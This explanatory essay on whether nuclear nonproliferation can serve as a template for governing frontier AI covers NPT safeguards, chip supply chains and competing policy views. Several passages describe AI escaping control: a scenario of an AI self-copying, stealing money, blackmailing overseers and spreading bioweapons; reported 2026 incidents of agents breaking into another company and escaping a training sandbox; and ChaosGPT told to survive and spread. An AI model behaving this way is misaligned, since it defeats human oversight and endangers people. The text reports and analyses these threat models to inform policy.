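# Nuclear nonproliferation as a template for governing frontier AI

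## How the nuclear nonproliferation regime works

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to limit how many countries hold nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s governments have pursued it with a treaty, an international inspectorate, export controls and the threat of sanctions, which diplomats collectively call the nonproliferation regime. Some people who fear that advanced AI may act autonomously and beyond human control want governments to treat frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) similarly, with export controls on a scarce input, inspections across borders and penalties for cheating. Critics answer that AI has uses nearly everywhere, that its costs fall, that anyone can copy software, and that no single catastrophe has shown its danger as Hiroshima did for the bomb.

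Governments built the nuclear regime piecemeal over some forty years, often in response to a failure. Nearly all of it depends on bomb material being very hard to make.

### Why a bomb needs a large plant

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. Materials that can sustain an explosive chain reaction are called fissile, and in practice bomb-makers use highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither can be mined in usable form. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (or variant of the element) that a uranium bomb needs, according to the 2001 safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Almost all the rest is uranium-238. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by mass, which differs by just over one percent,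 and must repeat the same step many times. The IAEA counts uranium as highly enriched if it contains at least 20 percent uranium-235, but weapon designers prefer about 90 percent.

Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Reactor operators produce it by irradiating uranium, which causes some of the uranium-238 to capture neutrons and decay into plutonium (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Fissile Materials Basics*). A second plant must then extract the plutonium from the spent fuel, which is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding.

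The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first bombs, cost $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. About 84 percent went to Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and Hanford, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the weapons, took about 4 percent. Enrichment has since become easier, because modern centrifuges need far less electricity and floor space than the wartime plants did. But Nuclear Monitor (2008), summarising a report by the independent International Panel on Fissile Materials, still described producing the enriched uranium or plutonium as the hardest step in making a weapon. A government that can keep track of this material can therefore worry less about who understands the physics.

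### The treaty's exchange of promises

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It sorts countries by a date. Under Article IX, in the text on the page of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a nuclear-weapon state is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China qualified. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it has built since. The two groups then exchange promises:

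- Article I: nuclear-weapon states will not hand nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them.
- Article II: non-nuclear-weapon states will not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them.
- Article III: non-nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. No party will supply them with such material, or with equipment specially designed to make or process fissile material, unless safeguards apply.
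- Article IV: all parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and undertake to share equipment, materials and knowledge as fully as possible.
- Article VI: all parties will negotiate "in good faith" towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament.

The NPT demands more of the non-nuclear-weapon states than of the five nuclear-weapon states. Inspectors check what the former do under Articles II and III, whereas Article VI obliges the latter to negotiate on disarmament but sets no deadline. The treaty also doesn't restrict how many warheads the five may build, or how powerful. It limits the number of states that may have nuclear weapons, but it sets no capability ceiling (a limit on what anyone may build, including those already ahead).

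Most of the world accepted these terms anyway. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2022* (2022) counted 186 non-weapon states in the treaty. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, though Article X lets any party leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered that party's supreme interests. The parties also hold regular review conferences, and the latest failed in 2026.

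### Safeguards, or bookkeeping with inspectors

Safeguards are the accounting, surveillance and inspection the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Their scope depends on the country. Of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024, 182 had comprehensive agreements, which cover all nuclear material in all peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states instead offer the agency a list of facilities to choose from. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept safeguards only on particular items.

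Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judge how alarming a loss of nuclear material is by comparing it with a "significant quantity". The IAEA defines this in the 2022 edition of its glossary as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for material lost in manufacturing and are not critical masses (the smallest amounts that will sustain a chain reaction). Some critics have long thought the thresholds too high; the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

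Inspectors also need a deadline. The agency estimates how long a well-prepared state would take to turn each form of material into the metal parts of a bomb, and it aims to detect a diversion within roughly that time. The table compares the conversion times in the 2022 glossary with the detection goals in the 2001 edition.

| Material | One significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
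|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In the top row, the time allowed for detection is longer than the time needed to make the parts of a bomb. A state that had everything else ready could take plutonium metal from a store and finish the parts some weeks before inspectors were due to notice. The margin is better with less dangerous materials, which is one reason so much nonproliferation policy tries to keep plutonium and highly enriched uranium out of civilian hands.

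The daily work resembles an audit. Each state divides its nuclear industry into areas and keeps books for each one. At the end of an accounting period the operator measures what is there, and a simple sum follows:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything, the amount of material unaccounted for would be zero. Real measurements have errors, and at a plant that handles powders and liquids, the errors grow with the amount of material that passes through. If a plant separates 800 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within one percent, the uncertainty is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. A thief could take that much gradually, and the loss could pass for measurement error. The IAEA therefore uses statistical targets. In 2001 it planned its sampling for a 90 percent chance of detection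 where it wanted a high probability and 20 percent where it accepted a low one, and it usually kept the false alarm rate at 5 percent or less.

Seals and cameras catch some of what material accounting misses. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera over a storage pond records what the cranes lift out. The IAEA plans for operators who falsify records, swap real fuel for dummies, or borrow material from another site during an inspection. The inspection system is fairly small for the work it does. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

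### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the material Iraq had declared where it should have been. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret weapons programme. Iraq had been separating uranium isotopes with giant electromagnets, a method that one of the Oak Ridge plants had used during the Second World War and that most experts had dismissed as obsolete. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not visited. Iraq had been installing the production machines at a separate site, Tarmiya.

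The International Atomic Energy Agency had in practice concentrated on whether a state's declaration was correct. The discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear program showed that the agency also had to check whether the declaration was complete. In 1993 it began a reform called Programme 93+2, which led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can sign in addition to its safeguards agreement. A state with a protocol in force reports on much more, including its uranium mines, and inspectors may visit places it has never declared as nuclear sites. The agency also started to take environmental samples during inspections, since enrichment and reprocessing leave particles that are hard to clean away. It began to assess each country's nuclear activities as a whole as well.

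The protocol is voluntary. By the IAEA's count, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force in mid-2025. Even with a protocol, the agency needs time before it will vouch that a country has no hidden nuclear material. It had reached that "broader conclusion" for 75 states and was still working on 63 others, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the European Union's diplomatic service. So for well over half the countries under safeguards, the IAEA does not give the assurance it lacked in Iraq.

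New agreements can leave the same gap. The United States and Saudi Arabia have planned a nuclear deal without the protocol, according to *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Inspectors already on a declared site could go anywhere on it at two hours' notice, but they would have no such right elsewhere. Under terms like these, inspectors could probably have entered the other buildings at Tuwaitha but not Tarmiya.

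### Export lists and the Security Council

Article III of the Nonproliferation Treaty forbids the export of "especially designed or prepared" equipment without safeguards, but it does not list that equipment. In 1971, a group of supplier countries began meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to write the list. The Zangger Committee's list is called the "trigger list" because selling an item on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards.

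India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under its guidelines, which date from 1978, members control technology as well as goods, ask buyers for physical protection, and restrict resale to third countries. The group added a second list after 1991 because Iraq had bought much of what it needed for its nuclear weapons program as ordinary industrial equipment. This list covers dual-use items, which have both peaceful and harmful applications, such as precision machine tools and certain high-strength metals. The group has no treaty of its own and no inspectorate. Its members agree on guidelines, and each government applies them through its own export law.

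If inspectors find cheating, the IAEA cannot punish the state itself. Its director general reports to a 35-country Board of Governors, which can find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but its five permanent members, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, each have a veto. Referral therefore works best against a country that no permanent member wants to protect. The hard cases are North Korea, which expelled its last inspectors in 2009, and Iran. The Council reimposed six resolutions on Iran in 2025, according to the four-power statement in Iran Watch's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025).

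### How much of the record belongs to the treaty

Kennedy warned in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He imagined a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. There are now nine nuclear powers: the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that the nine together held 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

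The gap between Kennedy's forecast and today's number of nuclear powers does not by itself show that the NPT limited proliferation, though the treaty's admirers often credit it with the difference. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his forecast described what might happen if diplomacy failed. His figure for 1970 was ten nuclear powers. There were at most six that year, when the NPT had only just taken effect, so something else was already holding the number down.

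Sceptics point to reasons other than the Non-Proliferation Treaty for why so few states have nuclear weapons. Making fissile material was expensive. West Germany and Japan had American protection and so had less need of their own bomb. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons work in the 1970s and 1980s under heavy pressure from Washington. The treaty's good record among its members also partly reflects who chose to join, since India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out to keep the option of a bomb.

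Defenders of the treaty can reply that these causes worked partly through it. A government finds it easier to forgo the bomb if inspectors are also watching its neighbours, and American pressure had more force on a government that had signed a promise not to build one. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. The treaty did not stop the programme, but IAEA inspections gave South Africa a way to convince others that it was over. The treaty probably deserves a real share of the credit, though nobody has found a way to measure it. Alliances and the difficulty of enrichment also helped, which matters to anyone who wants to copy the treaty for another technology.

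### How developers make a frontier model

Building a frontier AI model also requires a large plant and a costly input. The developer fills data centres with many thousands of specialised chips and gathers a vast body of text, computer code and images. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the next prediction. Further training on tasks and feedback enables the model to answer questions and carry out work. Developers call the computing power they use compute, and they measure a training run's total in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Training produces the model weights, which are the learned numbers, stored as files. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips to run them can use the model without repeating the training.

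## Why fear of an autonomous successor points to nonproliferation

Frontier AI needs a large plant and a costly input, so governments could try to control who builds it. Whether they should depends on what they fear. Many people who favour the nuclear template hold the successor view, which is that advanced AI may become an autonomous agent that humans cannot control and that could displace them. Others hold the normal-technology view, which is that AI is a powerful tool, like electricity or the internet, that spreads slowly enough for institutions to adapt. The journalist Derek Thompson argues in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that the most urgent disputes over AI policy come down to this disagreement.

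The argument from the successor view to a nuclear-style regime has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system outside human control endangers everyone, wherever someone built it.
2. Nobody could recall it.
3. Developers cannot yet guarantee that they will keep control of the most capable systems they hope to build.
4. So governments must limit the number of builders and check what those builders do.

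*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out all three premises. Hendrycks runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They write that if one state loses control of such a system, every other state is put at risk and nobody can go back to a safer arrangement.

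### Testing the premises

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which one AI system endangers everyone. It copies itself into scattered data centres, steals money online as North Korea has done, and blackmails people who might stop it. At worst it takes over humanoid robots and uses them to spread bioweapons. At each stage it has to defeat people trying to stop it with AI tools of their own.

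Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think those people would usually win. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capabilities will keep growing, but they think people can keep a capable system from gaining dangerous amounts of power and should focus their efforts there.

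Events in 2026 support a weaker version of the first premise. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. These incidents show that a developer can lose control of a system and that the system can get into other people's computers, but endangering everyone would take far more.

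Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a slower loss of control, in which companies and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse fall behind, until switching it off would wreck the economy. This is a serious worry, but it is a weak argument for nonproliferation. No system escapes in this scenario, and five approved suppliers could create the same dependence as five hundred.

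The second premise holds only for some systems. An operator can usually switch off a model that runs on its own machines. In 2025 the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update, and its operator took it down for a while. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses this episode to show how carelessly companies release AI. It does show that, but the recall also worked. Recall becomes impossible once there are copies beyond the operator's reach, either because the system made them or because someone published the weights. In that respect AI could be harder to contain than bomb material such as plutonium, which a thief can't copy.

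The third premise has the best support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that companies should train a model only if they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control, Stanciuc reported. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems that do AI research on their own, with each generation designing the next. Developers could not test the later rounds of that process without running the risk they wanted to measure.

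Narayanan and Kapoor think a guarantee is the wrong standard. Engineers already manage unreliable systems with audits, monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on what each component may access, and they expect these methods to improve as AI does. The AI Futures Project agrees that the methods work while AI is close to human level, but doubts they would work against something much more capable. It compares them to precautions that stop ordinary hackers but not a determined intelligence service. The two sides disagree more about how capable the monitored system will become than about the value of monitoring.

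In 2026, the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test and the sandbox escape happened during training, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not have prevented either. Both incidents are evidence against one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expect the risks of AI to come mainly from its deployment, where employers, regulators and customers can insist on safeguards.

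Even if all three premises are true, limiting the number of builders would greatly reduce the risk but not eliminate it. Suppose each builder separately runs a 1 percent risk of losing control. With *n* builders, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5 percent for five builders and just under 40 percent for fifty. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, some physicists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, set the acceptable risk at three in a million. For five builders to meet that standard together, each would have to keep its own risk below about 0.6 in a million, which only better methods of control or less dangerous systems could achieve.

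The risk each builder poses also depends on the other builders. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Stafford and colleagues (2022) modelled technology races and found them particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched. They also found that investment in safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. A regime that cut the field to two evenly matched rivals might therefore do less good than one would expect from the number of builders alone.

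### Who may build, or what anyone may build

The larger problem is the step from the premises to nonproliferation. Nonproliferation would let the leaders in AI keep the systems they have, as the NPT let the nuclear powers keep their weapons. Other governments could accept the NPT partly because a warhead does nothing until someone decides to use it, so they had to worry about the owners' intentions and competence. On the successor view, the owner's good intentions are not enough, because a system that escapes from the most careful laboratory is as dangerous as the same system escaping from the most reckless one.

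The leading developers are also likely to build such a system first. The AI Futures Project expects corporate AI to reach a dangerous level long before open-source AI does. If so, a regime that restricted everyone except the leaders would exempt the developers most likely to build what it was meant to prevent.

A capability ceiling answers this fear more directly, because it applies to the leaders too. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something close to one. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin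 pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where that first threshold should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement that would also restrain the leaders.

Supporters of nonproliferation can answer that a ceiling needs enforcement, and that inspectors can watch five companies more easily than five hundred. A ceiling would also fail if an outsider could build past it. These are good reasons to keep the number of builders small. But they justify nonproliferation as a way to enforce the ceiling, so the right number of builders depends on how many the inspectors can monitor.

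Fears that don't involve an autonomous successor also lead to nonproliferation. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had limited expertise when it released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the attack to suggest what a similar group might do with AI that could guide it through making a pathogen. Such an AI would be dangerous because it followed instructions. A government that fears a rival's army also has reason to deny it advanced chips, even if AI never becomes more than a tool. In both cases, those leading in AI can exempt themselves without contradiction, as the nuclear-weapon states did.

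These fears often appear together. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the UN in September 2026, they warned both of humans losing control of AI systems and of the systems reaching the wrong hands. A listener could reject the first warning entirely and still support strict export controls because of the second.

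In one case the successor view does lead directly to nonproliferation. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a single person could release a powerful AI agent with no safeguards and tell it to survive and spread. Someone has already tried this with a program called ChaosGPT, which was too weak to do harm. A person who wants an AI system to escape human control will not respect a ceiling or admit inspectors, so the only remedy is to prevent that person from getting the system.

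### Two proposals and the fears behind them

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) made the best-known comparison between AI governance and nuclear inspection. In it, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power would come under an international authority, which could inspect systems, demand audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The authority could find these projects by tracking computing power and energy use. Companies and open-source groups working well below the threshold would not need licences or audits.

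This proposal is based on the same worry as the successor view. The three men wrote of "existential risk" and described making superintelligence safe as an open research question. Yet they set no limit on the number of builders. The IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, whereas OpenAI's proposed authority would inspect the projects building the dangerous technology. The three men also suggested that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth in frontier capability.

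They rejected an outright halt. They wrote that the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year and the number of builders was growing, so stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Permanently keeping the number of builders small poses the same problem, because someone has to find the builders who don't declare themselves.

OpenAI has since emphasized the danger of concentrated power more. Altman told the Security Council that his two main fears were loss of control and AI concentrating power in too few hands. He asked for common standards that countries could verify, but said they should not lock in today's leading companies, Stanciuc reported. OpenAI's undated statement *Built for broad benefit* describes the safer future as one "where power is broadly distributed". Inspection and a ceiling are compatible with that future,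 but a short list of permitted builders is hard to reconcile with it. OpenAI has a commercial stake in the choice, since such a list would probably include it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* comes closer to the nuclear template in its methods, but its nonproliferation measures have a different target. Hendrycks and colleagues would restrain the great powers mainly by deterrence, with each state threatening to sabotage a rival's reckless AI project. They reserve nonproliferation for "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They argue that these actors are too unpredictable to deter, so governments have to limit what they can do.

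The central proposal is to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences, officials would record each chip's location, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Chips could report their own location and shut down if moved across a forbidden border. The plan also calls for companies to guard model weights against terrorists and against employees who might leak them on principle. It treats keeping out a superpower's spies as infeasible for companies. Trying would take years and drive away many of the Chinese researchers American companies depend on. Finally, the plan calls for an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

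The case for these measures depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues think it often does. A new pathogen can spread faster than scientists can develop a cure, and power and water companies sometimes run software with known flaws for years. Hendrycks and colleagues favour spreading the technology widely where defenders have the advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor think automated searches for software flaws favour defenders. Evidence from cybersecurity could go some way to settling this factual disagreement.

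Hendrycks and colleagues value nonproliferation for the time it would give governments to repair infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, but they do not expect it to last. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, arguing that armies want the hazardous capabilities and that nobody could verify that the other side had stopped. So although they hold the three premises, they do not call for a negotiated ceiling and instead hope that the threat of sabotage will postpone superintelligence.

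Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, shares some of their fears but puts resilience (society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm) ahead of enforced limits, and would add mutual promises of restraint. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), he favours this approach because he expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, and thinks a chain of serious incidents, including losses of control, is more likely than one sudden shift in power. His plan makes sense if early losses of control are survivable, but someone who fully accepts the first two premises has no reason to assume they would be.

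### The case against scarcity

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if AI is going to become superintelligent, nonproliferation looks appealing and perhaps even necessary, because governments could monitor a handful of developers. But they don't expect AI to become superintelligent, and they think nonproliferation would do harm in the future they do expect.

Their main point is that people can control AI systems without keeping them scarce. A hospital can decide which records an AI system may open, and a bank can require a person to approve large transfers. Those safeguards work the same way whether the world has five frontier models or five thousand. Many defences also work at the point of attack, so they apply to any attacker. For example, email filters and browser warnings catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

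Keeping frontier models scarce also creates risks. If thousands of products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A society that relies on scarcity may also neglect its other defences and be unready when someone leaks a model's weights or an adversary learns to train its own. And if only a few companies have frontier models, only their employees can study those models closely enough to find their flaws.

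Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to promote competition and open-weight models, which anyone can download, but they acknowledge that this might make a superintelligence harder to contain. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. For anyone who holds the successor view, the weak point is that a government can change its policy on open models but can't take back the ones that people have already downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although military competition is one of the main reasons a government might accept a poorly controlled system.

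The AI Futures Project disputes the claim that wide distribution makes society more resilient. It asks whether a government that had to tighten sanctions on terrorists quickly after an attack would rather deal with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The comparison holds for speed, since officials can give orders to a few companies faster than to many. But it does not address the worry about single points of failure, which applies to banks too, because a large bank's collapse does more damage than a small one's.

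The group also rejects the idea that safety advocates want to ban open-source AI while leaving corporations alone. It says real proposals mostly regulate companies or involve treaties, such as an agreement between the United States and China to both slow down or to keep chips from rogue states. The group claims that such measures reduce the concentration of power as well as the risk of losing control. That seems plausible for a mutual slowdown, which restrains the leaders, but much less so for denying chips to third countries, which would leave the two leaders further ahead.

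The AI Futures Project's strongest argument is that if developers cannot make any advanced system reliably loyal, giving everyone a system adds to the danger instead of offsetting it. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to use AI against attackers who use AI, but that works only if defenders can trust their AI. They call catastrophic disloyalty of this kind a speculative risk, because further research may show that the risk is zero. The incidents of 2026 make a zero risk harder to believe, though they do not show that the problem will become too big for monitoring and repair to handle.

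### What researchers take from the nuclear field

The nuclear comparison has a much wider use than the argument about a successor. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She sorted them into four groups by the problem they address:

| Problem | What researchers borrow |
|---|---|
| Early development of a transformative technology | Physicists' attempts at secrecy, and early plans for international control |
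| Rivalry between states | Theories of deterrence, and limits on a physical input |
| International institutions | The IAEA, arms control treaties and methods of verification |
| Safety regulation at home | Nuclear power licensing, liability law and incident reporting |

The first group comes closest to the successor view because it looks back to a time when scientists feared that anyone might build the bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep fission research secret, with limited success at best. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. The plan would have required the United States to give up its weapons, so it was closer to a ceiling than the NPT is. According to one work in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to make American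 dominance permanent. The same work argues that the NPT became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop others from joining them.

Hatz found that researchers agree on how AI differs from nuclear technology. AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, inspectors would struggle to verify what it can do, and governments do not share a view of its dangers as they did of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Researchers criticize the proposal for an "IAEA for AI" especially heavily on these grounds, and most who discuss it advise against copying the IAEA directly.

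She still thinks the comparison can be useful, even though it is imperfect. It can supply concepts for describing a rivalry and show which approaches have failed. It can also make radical ideas respectable. If serious governments once discussed handing the bomb to an international body, then international control of AI computing deserves a hearing. Differences can even make the comparison more useful, because working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is instructive.

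This defence is sensible but modest. Hatz included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so her 43 works cannot show how many researchers find the analogy convincing. Making a policy easier to discuss also does not necessarily make it more likely to work. Because software is hard to inspect, several researchers in her review focus on the hardware it runs on, but hardware is also an imperfect match for uranium. Sastry and colleagues (2024), who make the most detailed case for governing AI through computing power, note that chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and that publishing a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent.

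## Chips as the counterpart of fissile material

Advocates of a nuclear-style regime for AI settled on chips largely because the other inputs are harder to control. Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, and governments have little hope of keeping the first three from anyone determined to get them. Lennart Heim, then a compute researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, conceded in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023) that he could imagine better forms of governance than controlling hardware, but called it "the best one we have available".

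### Why compute is easier to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) rates each input to AI on how easily a government could detect it, keep people from using it, measure it, and find the few firms that supply it. Compute rates high on all four, and no other input rates high on any. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, but the reasons for them are fairly solid. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset, and the US government failed when it tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Skilled people are hard to compare, and a free country can't track them the way it tracks goods.

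A chip can serve only a limited number of users at once, and whoever holds it can unplug it. Officials can count chips and look up their speed. A large AI data centre can cover several football fields and needs building permits and tens of megawatts of power.

Chip controls can constrain AI developers only if developers need a lot of compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, growing 350 million-fold in 13 years. Developers paid for it because more compute had reliably produced better models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explicitly assumes that trend and says his proposals would be much less compelling without it. The compute needed for any given capability keeps shrinking, so the assumption holds better for the newest models than for last year's.

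Controls could also be narrow. According to Belfield, the best AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a government could regulate them without regulating the chips in phones, cars and washing machines.

### The supply chain and China's place in it

The production of AI chips depends on a few companies, and the supply chain is narrowest at an early stage, the manufacture of the photolithography machines that use light to transfer a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes them commercially. Each has more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). ASML also has 98.7 percent of the market for the older immersion DUV machines, which use deep ultraviolet light focused through water. By patterning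 a layer in several passes, a factory can use DUV machines to make chips of the "7-nanometre" generation, a label that no longer describes any measured size. China's best factories have reached that generation, which TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, reached in 2018. TSMC now produces 2-nanometre chips.

In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools* that China had started making its own DUV machines. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source, which is only one part of a lithography machine. The prototype produces 15 watts, according to Li (2026) in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, while the sources in ASML's commercial machines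 produce hundreds. Experts interviewed by Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years.

Low and colleagues expect Chinese DUV lithography machines to enter large-scale commercial use in the mid 2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s. They base the EUV date on a single precedent, ASML, which had early EUV machines in 2006 but did not see chipmakers use its machines in commercial production until 2019. China could move faster because it knows the method works and the state is paying. Similar forecasts have been wrong before. According to CyberScoop, President Truman and many of his aides expected the Soviet Union to need decades to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949. A Chinese EUV industry before 2030 still looks unlikely.

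In fabrication, the next stage, TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had 5.4 percent, close behind Samsung's 5.9 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures include revenue from every kind of chip, even simple ones, so they overstate SMIC's position in AI chips and understate TSMC's lead. TSMC already had about 90 percent of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below in 2020, according to Sastry and colleagues.

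AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data fast enough to keep them busy. The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026) puts SK hynix's share of revenue in this market at 50 percent, Samsung's at 33 percent and the American firm Micron's at 18 percent. Allowing for rounding, these three firms accounted for the whole market, so Chinese producers had no measurable share. Samsung's share had been 21 percent one quarter earlier, so customers can evidently switch suppliers quickly, but only among these three.

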